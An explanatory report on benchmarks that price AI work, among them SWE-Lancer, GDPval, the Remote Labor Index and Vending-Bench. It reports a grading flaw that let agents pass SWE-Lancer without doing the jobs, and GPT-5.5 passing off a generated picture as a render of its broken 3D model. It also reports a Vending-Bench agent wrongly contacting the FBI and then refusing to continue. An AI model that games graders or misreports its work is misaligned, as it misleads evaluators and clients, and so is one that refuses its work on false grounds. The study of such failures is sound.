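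On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, which, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), planned to invest $50 billion. In a joint statement that day, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for determining it remained the same, but they didn't give the definition.

Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that the companies had changed the terms again. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would breach their contract.

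| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether AGI exists | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a total cap |
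| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Reportedly 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI models on Azure, its cloud service | None |
| Where OpenAI can sell access to its models for use in other software | Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers | Any cloud |

The April announcement never uses the term AGI. It states that OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison, The Decoder and Directions on Microsoft all take to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the panel has gone, along with any formal duty for OpenAI to announce AGI. These readings are probably right, since the licence for models and products no longer depends on AGI, and the end of the revenue share now depends only on the date and the total paid. However,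 OpenAI's announcement doesn't say what happened to the panel or to Microsoft's access to research methods.

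## SWE-Lancer: $1 million of freelance programming jobs

In February 2025, OpenAI published a test based on money that a client had already paid to people, unlike the $100 billion in its contract with Microsoft, which no AI system had earned. In *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark*, Miserendino, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe over 1,400 programming jobs from Upwork with total payouts of $1 million, and ask whether the best AI models could earn that money.

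All the jobs came from one client, Expensify, which makes an app for managing expenses. Expensify counts 1,488 jobs, taken from its freelance programme and its public code. The cheapest paid $50 according to OpenAI and $250 according to Expensify, and the most expensive, a new feature, paid $32,000. Because SWE-Lancer tests work on only one company's app, an agent may do better or worse on jobs for other clients.

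### Coding tasks and manager tasks

In a coding task, the agent must fix a bug or build a feature. OpenAI then runs end-to-end tests, in which a program operates the app as a user would, for example by submitting an expense and checking that the right total appears. Experienced engineers verified the tests three times. Expensify considers end-to-end tests harder to game than unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time.

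In a manager task, the agent reads several freelancers' proposals for a job and picks one. The answer is correct if it matches the choice of the engineering manager who originally hired for the job. These tasks come from Expensify's process of reviewing proposals before awarding work.

Matching the manager's choice is a weaker standard than producing a working app, because two proposals may be equally good or the manager may have picked the worse one. The dollar value of a correct choice is also unclear. It is presumably the fee for the job, so an agent that picks the right proposal for a $1,000 repair would be credited with $1,000 without writing any code.

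### Scores since the launch

The best model at launch was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It passed 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the manager tasks, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Its imputed earnings were about $403,000.

Coding scores were far higher a year later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (5 February 2026) reports 81.4% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 76.0% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 74.6% for GPT-5.2. These scores seem to be the newest available. They cover only the coding tasks in SWE-Lancer Diamond, the part of the benchmark that OpenAI has made public.

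The 2025 and 2026 scores aren't strictly comparable. In July 2025, OpenAI revised the tasks so that agents no longer needed an internet connection, which had made results vary from run to run. It also ran the 2026 models at a very high reasoning setting, which lets them compute more before they answer. These changes probably explain only a small part of such a large rise, but the newer models may also have seen more of the answers in training.

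OpenAI no longer reported the result in dollars for GPT-5.3-Codex. The model's table contains only percentages, with no indication of whether they are shares of the jobs or of the payouts.

OpenAI then left SWE-Lancer out of its main announcements, starting with GPT-5.4, the next major model. The benchmark is also missing from *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI did not explain why in any of these announcements. It may still run the test, since it said in 2025 that it would also publish results in its system cards, the longer technical documents that accompany new models. Or it may have moved on to harder tests, since the best score was already above 80%.

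### What a price measures

Expensive jobs should be harder on average, because a freelancer who expects a job to take a week won't do it for an hour's pay, and a client who can't find anyone usually has to offer more. The price also shows that somebody wanted the work done, which isn't true of most exam questions.

However, clients don't always set prices job by job. Roumy, an outside contributor, reports in the personal account *The Expensify Bot Trap* that Expensify offered $250 per bug fix. At a flat rate, a repair that takes ten minutes pays the same as one that takes two days. Prices also depend on how urgent the job is and what else the freelancers could earn, and Expensify recruits them worldwide.

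Even a perfect measure of how hard a job is for people might not show how hard it is for AI. Renaming a button in 300 files could take a person an afternoon and an agent a minute. A person might notice that an animation looks jerky, while a model that works mainly from the code could miss it. OpenAI could check how well price predicts difficulty for AI by publishing pass rates for each price range. If agents passed 90% of the $250 jobs and 30% of those above $5,000, price would clearly help predict which jobs are hard for them.

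Price is a poor measure of value too. It normally lies somewhere between the least the freelancer would accept and the most the client would pay, which can be far apart. If a bug costs a company $5,000 a day in lost sales and a freelancer fixes it for $250, an agent that makes the same repair is credited with $250, although the repair is worth thousands. A client can also pay $10,000 for a feature that nobody uses. The SWE-Lancer total is best understood as what Expensify spent on human labour for these jobs.

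BountyBench applies a similar idea to computer security, using the rewards that organisations pay for reports of flaws in their software. These rewards tend to depend on how much damage a flaw could do and how much the organisation can afford. A dangerous flaw can be easy to find, so a high reward total may show that an agent can find serious flaws without showing that those flaws were hard to find. An agent tested on an old case also doesn't have to find the flaw before anyone else reports it, as the person who earned the original reward did.

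### How a few large jobs dominate the total

The average SWE-Lancer job paid about $672. The $32,000 feature paid as much as about 48 average jobs, or 128 repairs at $250 each. It accounts for 3.2% of the total pay, though it is less than 0.1% of the jobs.

This matters when the testers rank agents. A hypothetical smaller benchmark has 100 repairs at $250 each and one feature at $32,000, for a total of $57,000. Agent A is good at repairs but can't build the feature, while agent B builds the feature but completes only ten repairs.

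| Agent | Jobs completed | Share of jobs | Imputed earnings | Share of money |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 90 repairs | 89% | $22,500 | 39% |
| B | 10 repairs and the feature | 11% | $34,500 | 61% |

A completes far more jobs than B but earns far less money. Even if A completed all 100 repairs, it would earn only $25,000. A company with many small bugs should still prefer A. B may be better at large projects, but the only evidence for that is a single success.

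A total that depends on a few jobs is also less reliable. Suppose an agent has the same chance *p* of passing each job and the results are independent. If all *n* jobs pay the same, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the error due to luck, is:

**√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)**

When prices differ, the same formula works for the share of money if *n* is replaced by the effective number of jobs:

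**effective number = (sum of the prices)² ÷ (sum of the squared prices)**

The imaginary benchmark has 101 jobs, but its effective number of jobs is only about 3.2. For an agent that passes half the jobs on average, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for the share of jobs passed and 28 points for the share of money earned.

SWE-Lancer is much less lopsided than this, but the effect is still large. If the other 1,487 jobs split the remaining $968,000 equally, the $32,000 feature alone would reduce the effective number of jobs from 1,488 to about 600. The other prices vary a lot, so the true figure is lower still. OpenAI could easily address this by always publishing the share of jobs next to the dollar total.

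### Guessing among proposals

An agent that does nothing should earn $0 on the coding tasks, because the tests ought to fail if nobody repairs the app. τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, fails this check. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and beat an agent based on GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024. The empty replies passed because some tasks involve impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and the correct response is to leave the booking alone.

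Manager tasks have a similar weakness, since an agent can pick a proposal at random. If there are *k* proposals and one correct answer, it will be right 1 time in *k*. Its expected earnings are:

**expected earnings = total value of the manager tasks ÷ *k***

If *k* varies, the testers can divide each task's price by its own number of proposals and add up the results.

The guessing baseline also changes the meaning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 44.9%. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *s* of the tasks and guesses the rest at random. Its score is then *s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *k*, which gives:

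***s* = (score − 1/*k*) ÷ (1 − 1/*k*)**

The table shows the results for different numbers of proposals if manager tasks make up half of the $1 million, a share chosen only for illustration.

| Proposals per task | Correct by guessing | Random agent's expected earnings | Share that Claude 3.5 Sonnet knew, if it guessed the rest |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 50% | $250,000 | None (its score is below chance) |
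| 3 | 33% | $167,000 | 17% |
| 4 | 25% | $125,000 | 27% |
| 5 | 20% | $100,000 | 31% |

If each manager task offered five proposals, an agent choosing at random would still be credited with $100,000 on average. If each offered four, correcting for lucky guesses would put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 27% on the manager tasks, almost the same as its 26.2% on coding.

Expensify was surprised that models did better at management than at coding, and suggested that AI might first join software teams "as an advisor rather than a coder". That conclusion is premature unless the gap remains after subtracting the score expected from guessing. Random choice may also be too easy a baseline. If human managers tend to favour the first proposal or the most detailed one, an agent could beat random choice by following the same simple rule, without understanding the software.

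### Public answers and faulty tests

Expensify's code is public, so researchers can easily recreate the original jobs, but the finished repairs are public too. An agent with internet access might find the solution, and a model might have learned it in training. A model might also recognise the winning proposal for a manager task from the repair that Expensify adopted.

Expensify argues that its end-to-end tests guard against models that memorise patterns. The tests can catch a model that has learned to satisfy a narrow test without repairing the app, but a memorised copy of the real repair would still pass them.

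SWE-Lancer no longer needs an internet connection, so testers can stop agents from looking up answers. This doesn't help if a model has already learned them. Keeping part of the benchmark private doesn't help either, because the answers are still in Expensify's public code. The Netflix Prize, by contrast, could use test data that competitors had never seen.

A rough calculation shows how much memorisation would be needed to explain the rise in scores. If a model remembers the answers to a share *m* of the coding tasks and passes a share *s* of the others, its score is *m* + (1 − *m*) × *s*. If GPT-5.3-Codex remembered 30% of the answers, it would still need to pass 73% of the remaining tasks to score 81.4%. It would need to remember about 75% of the answers to reach that score while passing only 26.2% of the rest, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at launch. Memorisation on that scale seems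 unlikely, though familiarity with Expensify's code could also help a model on jobs whose answers it had never seen. Testing models on jobs that Expensify posted after their training ended would be much more convincing than this calculation.

Faulty tests are another problem. Zhu and colleagues found flaws in how seven of ten popular agent benchmarks judged success. In July 2025, they reported that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer without completing any of the jobs, because the testing system didn't block access to the files used to grade its work. This doesn't show that any published score was obtained that way. In its note on the revised tasks, OpenAI mentions only the internet connection, so it is unclear whether the company has fixed the weakness.

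Similar benchmarks have had less dramatic faults. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix problems in public software projects. Engineers checked its tests by hand, but earlier research cited by Zhu and colleagues found that agents could pass 5.2% of its tasks with incorrect repairs, and that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result. In KernelBench, which tests highly optimised code for graphics chips, narrow tests raised the share of code judged correct by about 31 percentage points.

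Faulty tests can also make agents look worse than they are. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, changes to real websites broke 13 of the 46 problems in one section, which lowered the leading open-source agent's score there by 28 points.

Scoring in dollars gives some of these errors much more weight than others. A faulty test on a $50 repair hardly affects an agent's imputed earnings, but one on the $32,000 feature changes them by $32,000. Engineers with limited time to check the tests should therefore start with the highest-paying jobs.

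### From a passing test to a payment

An agent that passes a coding task in SWE-Lancer has done only part of what Expensify pays freelancers for. The company's reviewers also check the code's quality and whether it slows down the app. Expensify normally waits at least a week after a fix reaches users before paying, in case it has broken something else.

Working code doesn't always get through this process. Roumy spent three days writing five repairs, and an automated program closed all of them within minutes. He considered them solid but earned nothing. A benchmark that tested only whether the code worked could have credited an agent with $1,250 for the same five repairs.

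The score also leaves out the client's cost of checking repairs. In SWE-Lancer, an agent can fail a job without penalty, and the tests immediately identify the repairs that work. A real client usually has to pay someone to check them. If each check takes an engineer one hour at $50, an agent that succeeds 26.2% of the time needs 3.8 attempts per working repair on average, so the client spends about $191 on checking for each $250 job. At a success rate of 81.4%, the cost falls to about $61.

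The savings from using an agent can therefore grow much faster than its score. They also depend on how easily people can recognise bad work, which automated tests can't measure. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, two later benchmarks based on paid work, use human judges instead.

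## GDPval and the Remote Labor Index: paid work judged by people

OpenAI published GDPval in October 2025, the same month that the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index. GDPval consists of office tasks that take a professional about a day, and the Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects worth about $144,000 in total. In the first results, the best model matched or beat professionals on nearly half of GDPval's tasks, while the best agent did acceptable work on only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's projects.

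### How GDPval selects and grades tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). From each, it picked roughly five occupations with the highest total wages, as long as at least 60% of the work was digital.

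Wages have little influence on the score after that, because every occupation has about 30 tasks in the full set of 1,320 and five in the public set of 220. Concierges, who earn $1.8 billion a year in total, count as much as general and operations managers, who earn $477 billion.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on their own work. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, and each task went through about five human reviews. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026), gives the example of an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer who must prepare a quote in Excel from a price list, following certain international standards.

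OpenAI grades a model by showing the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, including the professional's, to an expert in the same occupation. The model wins if the expert prefers its work to the professional's and ties if the expert considers them equally good. OpenAI ran each model three times per task and had three experts grade each result, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model on the public set. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

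The headline score usually adds wins and ties together, so 50% doesn't mean that a model is as good as a professional. If a share *t* of comparisons are ties, an equally good competitor would win half of the rest, and its score would be:

***t* + (1 − *t*) ÷ 2 = (1 + *t*) ÷ 2**

With 14% ties, for example, an equally good competitor would score 57%.

### GDPval scores and the cost of checking

Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch, with 47.6%. By February 2026, the top official score was 74%, from GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%. OpenAI's graders therefore placed it well ahead of the professionals on these tasks. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored three points lower, but it won 50% and tied 21%, so it was ten points behind on wins alone.

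Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs GDPval-AA, its own version of the public tasks. In the version that Brand and Burnham describe, an AI judge compares models' work only with other models' work, so the results can rank models but can't show whether they match professionals.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's Elo rating was about 45 points lower than that of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, this means the judge would prefer Sol's work to Astra's about 56% of the time. Astra may have stopped working too soon, since it took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1.

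OpenAI also estimated how much money a model would save if a professional checked its work and redid the task whenever the model's version wasn't good enough. If *w* is the model's win rate:

**expected cost = running the model + checking + (1 − *w*) × human work**

At median US wages, the human work cost $361 per task and checking cost $86. GPT-5 cost less than $1 to run, but its win rate was 39%, so the expected cost was about $307. That made it only 1.18 times cheaper than a professional, compared with 474 times before anyone checked its work. The break-even win rate is about 24%, the cost of checking divided by the cost of the human work. GPT-4o won just 12.5% of the time, so using it cost more than having a professional do the task. With GPT-5.2 Pro's 60% win rate and the same other costs, the expected cost would fall to about $231.

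Patwardhan and colleagues warn that this estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 work that had lost its comparisons, they rated about 3% of it as catastrophic, which is nearly 2% of all tasks. If reviewers missed these mistakes, an average cost of about $3,000 each would cancel the $54 that GPT-5 saved per task.

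### How the Remote Labor Index works

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They filtered the initial 550 projects, added some from elsewhere, and ended up with 240. These cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and represent over 6,000 hours of work. One project, a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five short animations of their features, took the freelancer 60 hours.

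An agent receives the client's brief and any input files, and must deliver everything without asking questions. Three human evaluators then compare the result with the freelancer's work and decide by majority whether "a reasonable client" would accept it. If the freelancer's version has minor flaws, they tolerate similar flaws in the agent's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

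The freelancers' work passes by definition, because the researchers kept only projects that a human had completed successfully. The researchers give no score for a second freelancer attempting the same projects. Another competent person might well fail some of them, particularly without the chance to ask the client questions, so it would be a mistake to treat 100% as the normal human score.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

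At launch, the best agent was Manus, a commercial product that can carry out long tasks on a computer. Scale AI concluded that the fear of imminent, widespread automation "is not supported by the data". Nine months later, the best score was six times higher. The rates in the table come from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, and the numbers of projects are calculated from those rates.

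| Date | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | About 38 |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported Fable 5's original score as 16.1%, based on the 218 projects that evaluators had graded before the US government restricted access to the model. That is 35 successes, so the score would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all the ungraded projects. The Center for AI Safety has since lowered the score to 15.8%. Fable 5 still led Scale Labs' leaderboard in late July, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

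The differences between the early agents were tiny. An agent at 2.5% had completed only one more project than an agent at 2.1%. Fable 5's lead is much harder to attribute to chance, because the standard error of its score is only about 2.4 percentage points.

The agents' working conditions also improved. In the original tests, some agents had an hour per project by default, and none could spend more than $30 on computing. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, for the July results, agents had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also criticised each piece of work so that the first could improve it. The Center reasonably wanted to avoid understating what the models could do, but these changes mean that better models explain only part of the rise. Running one of the 2025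 models under the new conditions would show how large that part is.

### Why agents do worse on the Remote Labor Index

The length of the projects alone probably doesn't explain much of the gap between the two benchmarks. Remote Labor Index projects took freelancers 28.9 hours on average (half took less than 11.5 hours), compared with about seven hours for a GDPval task. Models do worse on GDPval's longer tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index stay flat or rise slightly as the human time increases. Agents still can't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they can finish some digital art in minutes.

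The type of work matters more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and agents usually deliver text or Microsoft Office files. The Remote Labor Index includes video, architecture, music, games and 3D models. Mazeika and colleagues found that 46% of the early agents' work was poor quality, 36% was incomplete and 18% contained corrupted files; some work had more than one of these problems. One agent made an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The agents succeeded mainly in audio, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

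The researchers also widened the gap by leaving out content writing and related categories, because AI could already do many of those projects and they "would not provide much information". This is a sensible way to keep a test difficult, but it makes the automation rate a poor estimate of how much freelance work AI can do. Fable 5's score would rise from 15.8% to about 29% if the benchmark had 60 extra writing projects and the model completed 48 of them.

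The completeness of the brief seems less important, because both benchmarks give the agent all the information it needs. But GDPval's requests are often very explicit, even telling the model where to find particular data. When OpenAI cut them to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

The rules for passing also differ, but neither benchmark is consistently stricter. On GDPval, a usable report loses if the professional's is slightly better. Experts who reviewed GPT-5's losses again rated nearly half as acceptable but weaker than the human's work, and evaluators for the Remote Labor Index might have passed some of these. But a GDPval report with a serious mistake can still win if the professional's is worse, while a freelance project usually fails if one essential file is missing or unusable. If an agent has an independent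 80% chance of getting each of five files right, it has a 33% chance of getting all five right.

### Judging by appearance

Graders can be swayed by how professional a piece of work looks. When GDPval launched, Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher than GPT-5. Claude was particularly good at formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly.

OpenAI then told GPT-5 to convert its files to images and check them for errors before submitting them. The share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The instructions made GPT-5's work more useful to a client without making the model any better at accounting or law.

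The comparisons weren't perfectly blind either, because graders could sometimes guess which work came from an AI. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

GDPval's graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win or a loss as half an agreement. If they had picked winners by tossing coins, they would have agreed 50% of the time. The Remote Labor Index reports 94.4% agreement, which sounds far better, but agreement is easy when nearly everything fails. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects completely at random would agree about as often:

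**0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 95%**

The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every piece of work that the evaluators had passed. Two of them also judged 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found none that the evaluators had wrongly failed. With so small a sample, the true share of wrongly failed work could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, more than twice the best automation rate at launch.

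Outsiders can't easily repeat these checks because only ten of the 240 projects are public. This keeps the answers out of models' training data, but it may also be why Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page.

GPT-5.5 clearly gamed an architecture project in which the client wanted 3D models and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. It produced a malformed 3D model with no textures, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that didn't come from the model. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D model and comparing it with the picture.

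AI judges seem especially bad at catching this sort of thing. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until its pass rate for earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while the human evaluators passed 6.25%. Even if it correctly passed everything the humans did, it must also have passed a share *f* of the work they rejected:

**6.25% + 93.75% × *f* = 17.9%, so *f* ≈ 12%**

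The 12% error rate almost tripled the score because few projects deserved to pass. The same rate might be tolerable if half of them did. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators, so it is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much work they can do. The ranking might also become unreliable if developers trained their models to score well with the judge.

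OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agrees with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other. But the grader is based on GPT-5, and it agrees with the experts less often when grading work from OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models often favour their own answers, and don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

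### APEX-Agents and the gap between tasks and jobs

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) introduced a third benchmark of professional work in January 2026. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The best model at launch, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 24.0% of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 30% by February. Although all three professions are well paid, the score isn't expressed in money.

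The tasks take people about two hours on average. The agent works in one of 33 simulated workplaces, which contain duplicate files and documents about unrelated clients, so it has to work out what is relevant. An AI judge checks the answer against a list of criteria. According to *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), which tests agents on the same tasks, an answer must meet every criterion to pass. An agent with a low score can therefore have produced many nearly correct answers. For example, if a task had ten criteria and an agent met each one 90% of the time, independently, it would pass only 35% of the time.

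The benchmark's creators also used language models to make the tasks harder. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how unrepresentative of real work this made the tasks.

Brand and Burnham compared all three benchmarks in February 2026. They expect agents to become more useful in practice as scores improve, but don't think high scores would mean AI could do whole jobs. In each benchmark, the agent receives one well-defined request and submits one set of results. It doesn't have to find out what a client really wants, respond to feedback or consider a company's wider strategy. They expect agents with high scores to change office jobs as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time doing the work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

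They also found smaller problems. About 5% of GDPval's public tasks ask for predictions or plans for a period that is now in the past, so a model with web access can look up what happened. But all three benchmarks may have understated what models could do, because the agents' tools were poorly suited to the work. The July results for the Remote Labor Index mostly corrected this.

The benchmarks' developers accept most of these limits. Patwardhan and colleagues say that GDPval leaves out physical work, communication between people and tasks that rely heavily on unwritten knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require teamwork or contact with the client, and they note that an agent with a perfect score could still be worse than people at work the benchmark doesn't cover. They argue that an AI able to automate all current remote work would probably have the general skills to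 learn new jobs. That is plausible, but a perfect score on 240 self-contained projects would be much weaker evidence of those skills than automating all remote work. The Center for AI Safety's claim that the rising score "directly captures" the pace of remote-work automation is therefore too strong.

OpenAI's data on review times give a rough idea of the gap between automating tasks and automating a job. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to review a GDPval task, about 27% of the 404 minutes a professional takes to complete it. Suppose an accountant spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week on self-contained tasks like these. If an AI did all of them perfectly, the accountant would still need about 4.3 hours to check them. The accountant would save 11.7 hours, or 29% of the week, and the other 24 hours of work would be unchanged.

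### What the prices add

OpenAI gives every GDPval task a dollar value by multiplying the time it takes by the median hourly wage for the occupation. The average is $391, though nobody paid these amounts. OpenAI's headline results are win rates, so the dollar values don't affect a model's score.

The Remote Labor Index reports each agent's imputed earnings, which are the total price of the projects it completed successfully. Some of these prices are the freelancers' own estimates of a fair fee. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2%. The six projects it completed successfully were worth an average of $287, compared with $633 for the whole benchmark. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same automation rate, but Grok earned $858 and Claude earned $1,280.

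The July results don't include earnings, so Fable 5's share of the money is unknown. If its 38 or so projects were worth as much on average as Manus's, it would have earned about $10,900, or 7.6% of the total. If they were typical of the whole benchmark, its share would be closer to 16%. A single project could change either estimate a lot, because the most expensive one cost $22,500, nearly 16% of the total.

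Prices add little information about difficulty, because they correlate closely with how long the freelancers took (0.785 on logarithmic scales), and longer projects aren't clearly harder for AI. Most of the prices with known dates are from the past five years, and they aren't adjusted for inflation. *Work at the Frontier*, which OpenAI published with Upwork in November 2026, reports that demand for freelance work is shifting as more people use AI, so a fixed set of old projects will gradually become less representative of what clients buy.

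Prices are most useful for working out whether an agent would save a client money. Mazeika and colleagues do this with a measure called autoflation, which is the fall in the cost of completing all the projects if clients use the cheapest acceptable method for each one:

**autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest acceptable method ÷ total cost using freelancers)**

If the agent fails a project, the client pays the freelancer's price. The formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts, as if clients knew in advance which projects the agent could do.

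Suppose a client has ten projects that would cost $200 each from a freelancer. An agent costs $10 per attempt and succeeds on one. Autoflation is 9.5%, because using the agent for that project saves $190 of the $2,000 total. But a client who doesn't know which project will succeed has to try the agent on all ten. The attempts cost $100 and a freelancer still has to do the other nine projects for $1,800, so the client saves only $100, or 5%. If checking each attempt costs another $10, the client saves nothing.

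## Vending-Bench: a simulated shop scored by its bank balance

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench has an agent run a vending machine for a simulated year and scores the agent by its bank balance at the end, whereas GDPval and the Remote Labor Index score one finished piece of work at a time. An agent that overpays for stock in the first month has less to spend in the second, so early mistakes can affect the whole year.

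### How the simulation works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep its machine on a street in San Francisco. It searches the internet for wholesalers and orders from them by email. The goods arrive at a storage facility, and the agent moves them into the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash. Sales depend on price, the day of the week, the season and the weather. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to Andon's page for Vending-Bench 2, the current version.

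Andon tells the agent in its prompt that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" after one year. Unsold stock doesn't count toward the score, so a sensible agent runs down its stock before the last day.

An agent that did nothing would finish with about $0, because the daily fee would use up its initial $500 in 250 days. Andon ends a run early if the agent can't pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. xAI's Grok 4.3 averaged $35, hardly better than an agent that did nothing.

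A simple example shows which skills matter most. Suppose an agent buys cans for $1 each, its machine sells ten a day at $2 each, and every 10% increase in price cuts sales by 15%.

**daily profit = (price − wholesale cost) × cans sold**

The agent makes $10 a day at $2 a can. If it experimented until it found the best price, about $2.17, it would make only 21 cents more. If it kept the price at $2 but persuaded the supplier to charge 50 cents instead of $1, it would make $15 a day. An agent has far more to gain from buying cheaply than from fine-tuning its prices, unless those prices are badly wrong. This fits Andon's finding that the best models get good prices from suppliers, either by bargaining persistently or by looking elsewhere. They also keep using their tools at a steady rate all year.

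### The 2025 version

The original Vending-Bench, from February 2025, had the same starting balance and daily fee but counted unsold stock in the score. Its human baseline was one beginner, who spent five hours on the task and finished with $844. That result shows very little about what people can do, and nothing about what an experienced vending machine operator would earn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, though its worst run ended below $500.

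The original Vending-Bench is best known for its agents' breakdowns. The Decoder describes a run in which a Claude agent wrongly decided that it had to close the business, tried to contact the FBI and then refused to continue, saying the matter was now for law enforcement. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent increasingly wild legal threats to a supplier it mistakenly believed had cheated it. The researchers found that every model had some runs that went off course, often after the model misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order.

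For Vending-Bench 2, Andon added problems it had seen with real vending machines. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or swap the goods after agreeing to a deal, and reliable ones can go out of business. Deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Andon also gave agents better tools for notes and reminders, so balances from the two versions aren't comparable.

### Scores in late 2026

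The newest scores come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from 15 November, which puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first. Most of the others come from Andon Labs' leaderboard and its September post, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The table leaves out some models, so it isn't a full ranking.

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---:|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |
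| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |

Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged just over $8,000, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. The best score roughly doubled in the next nine months.

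Andon estimates that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, nearly four times Carbon's balance. Epoch AI concludes from this that the top models achieve only a small fraction of skilled human performance. That goes too far, because the $63,000 is a calculation that no person is known to have matched. It works out to $173 a day, so a machine that made $1 on each item would have to sell one about every eight minutes, day and night. Simulated demand may be that high, but a person would have to run the simulated machine to show that the sum is achievable.

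On MerchantBench, another benchmark of agents in business, the best agent reached 27.3% of the human mean when the benchmark came out in July 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon's balance is about 26% of Andon's estimate, but the similarity is probably a coincidence, since the tasks differ and only MerchantBench's percentage is based on human results.

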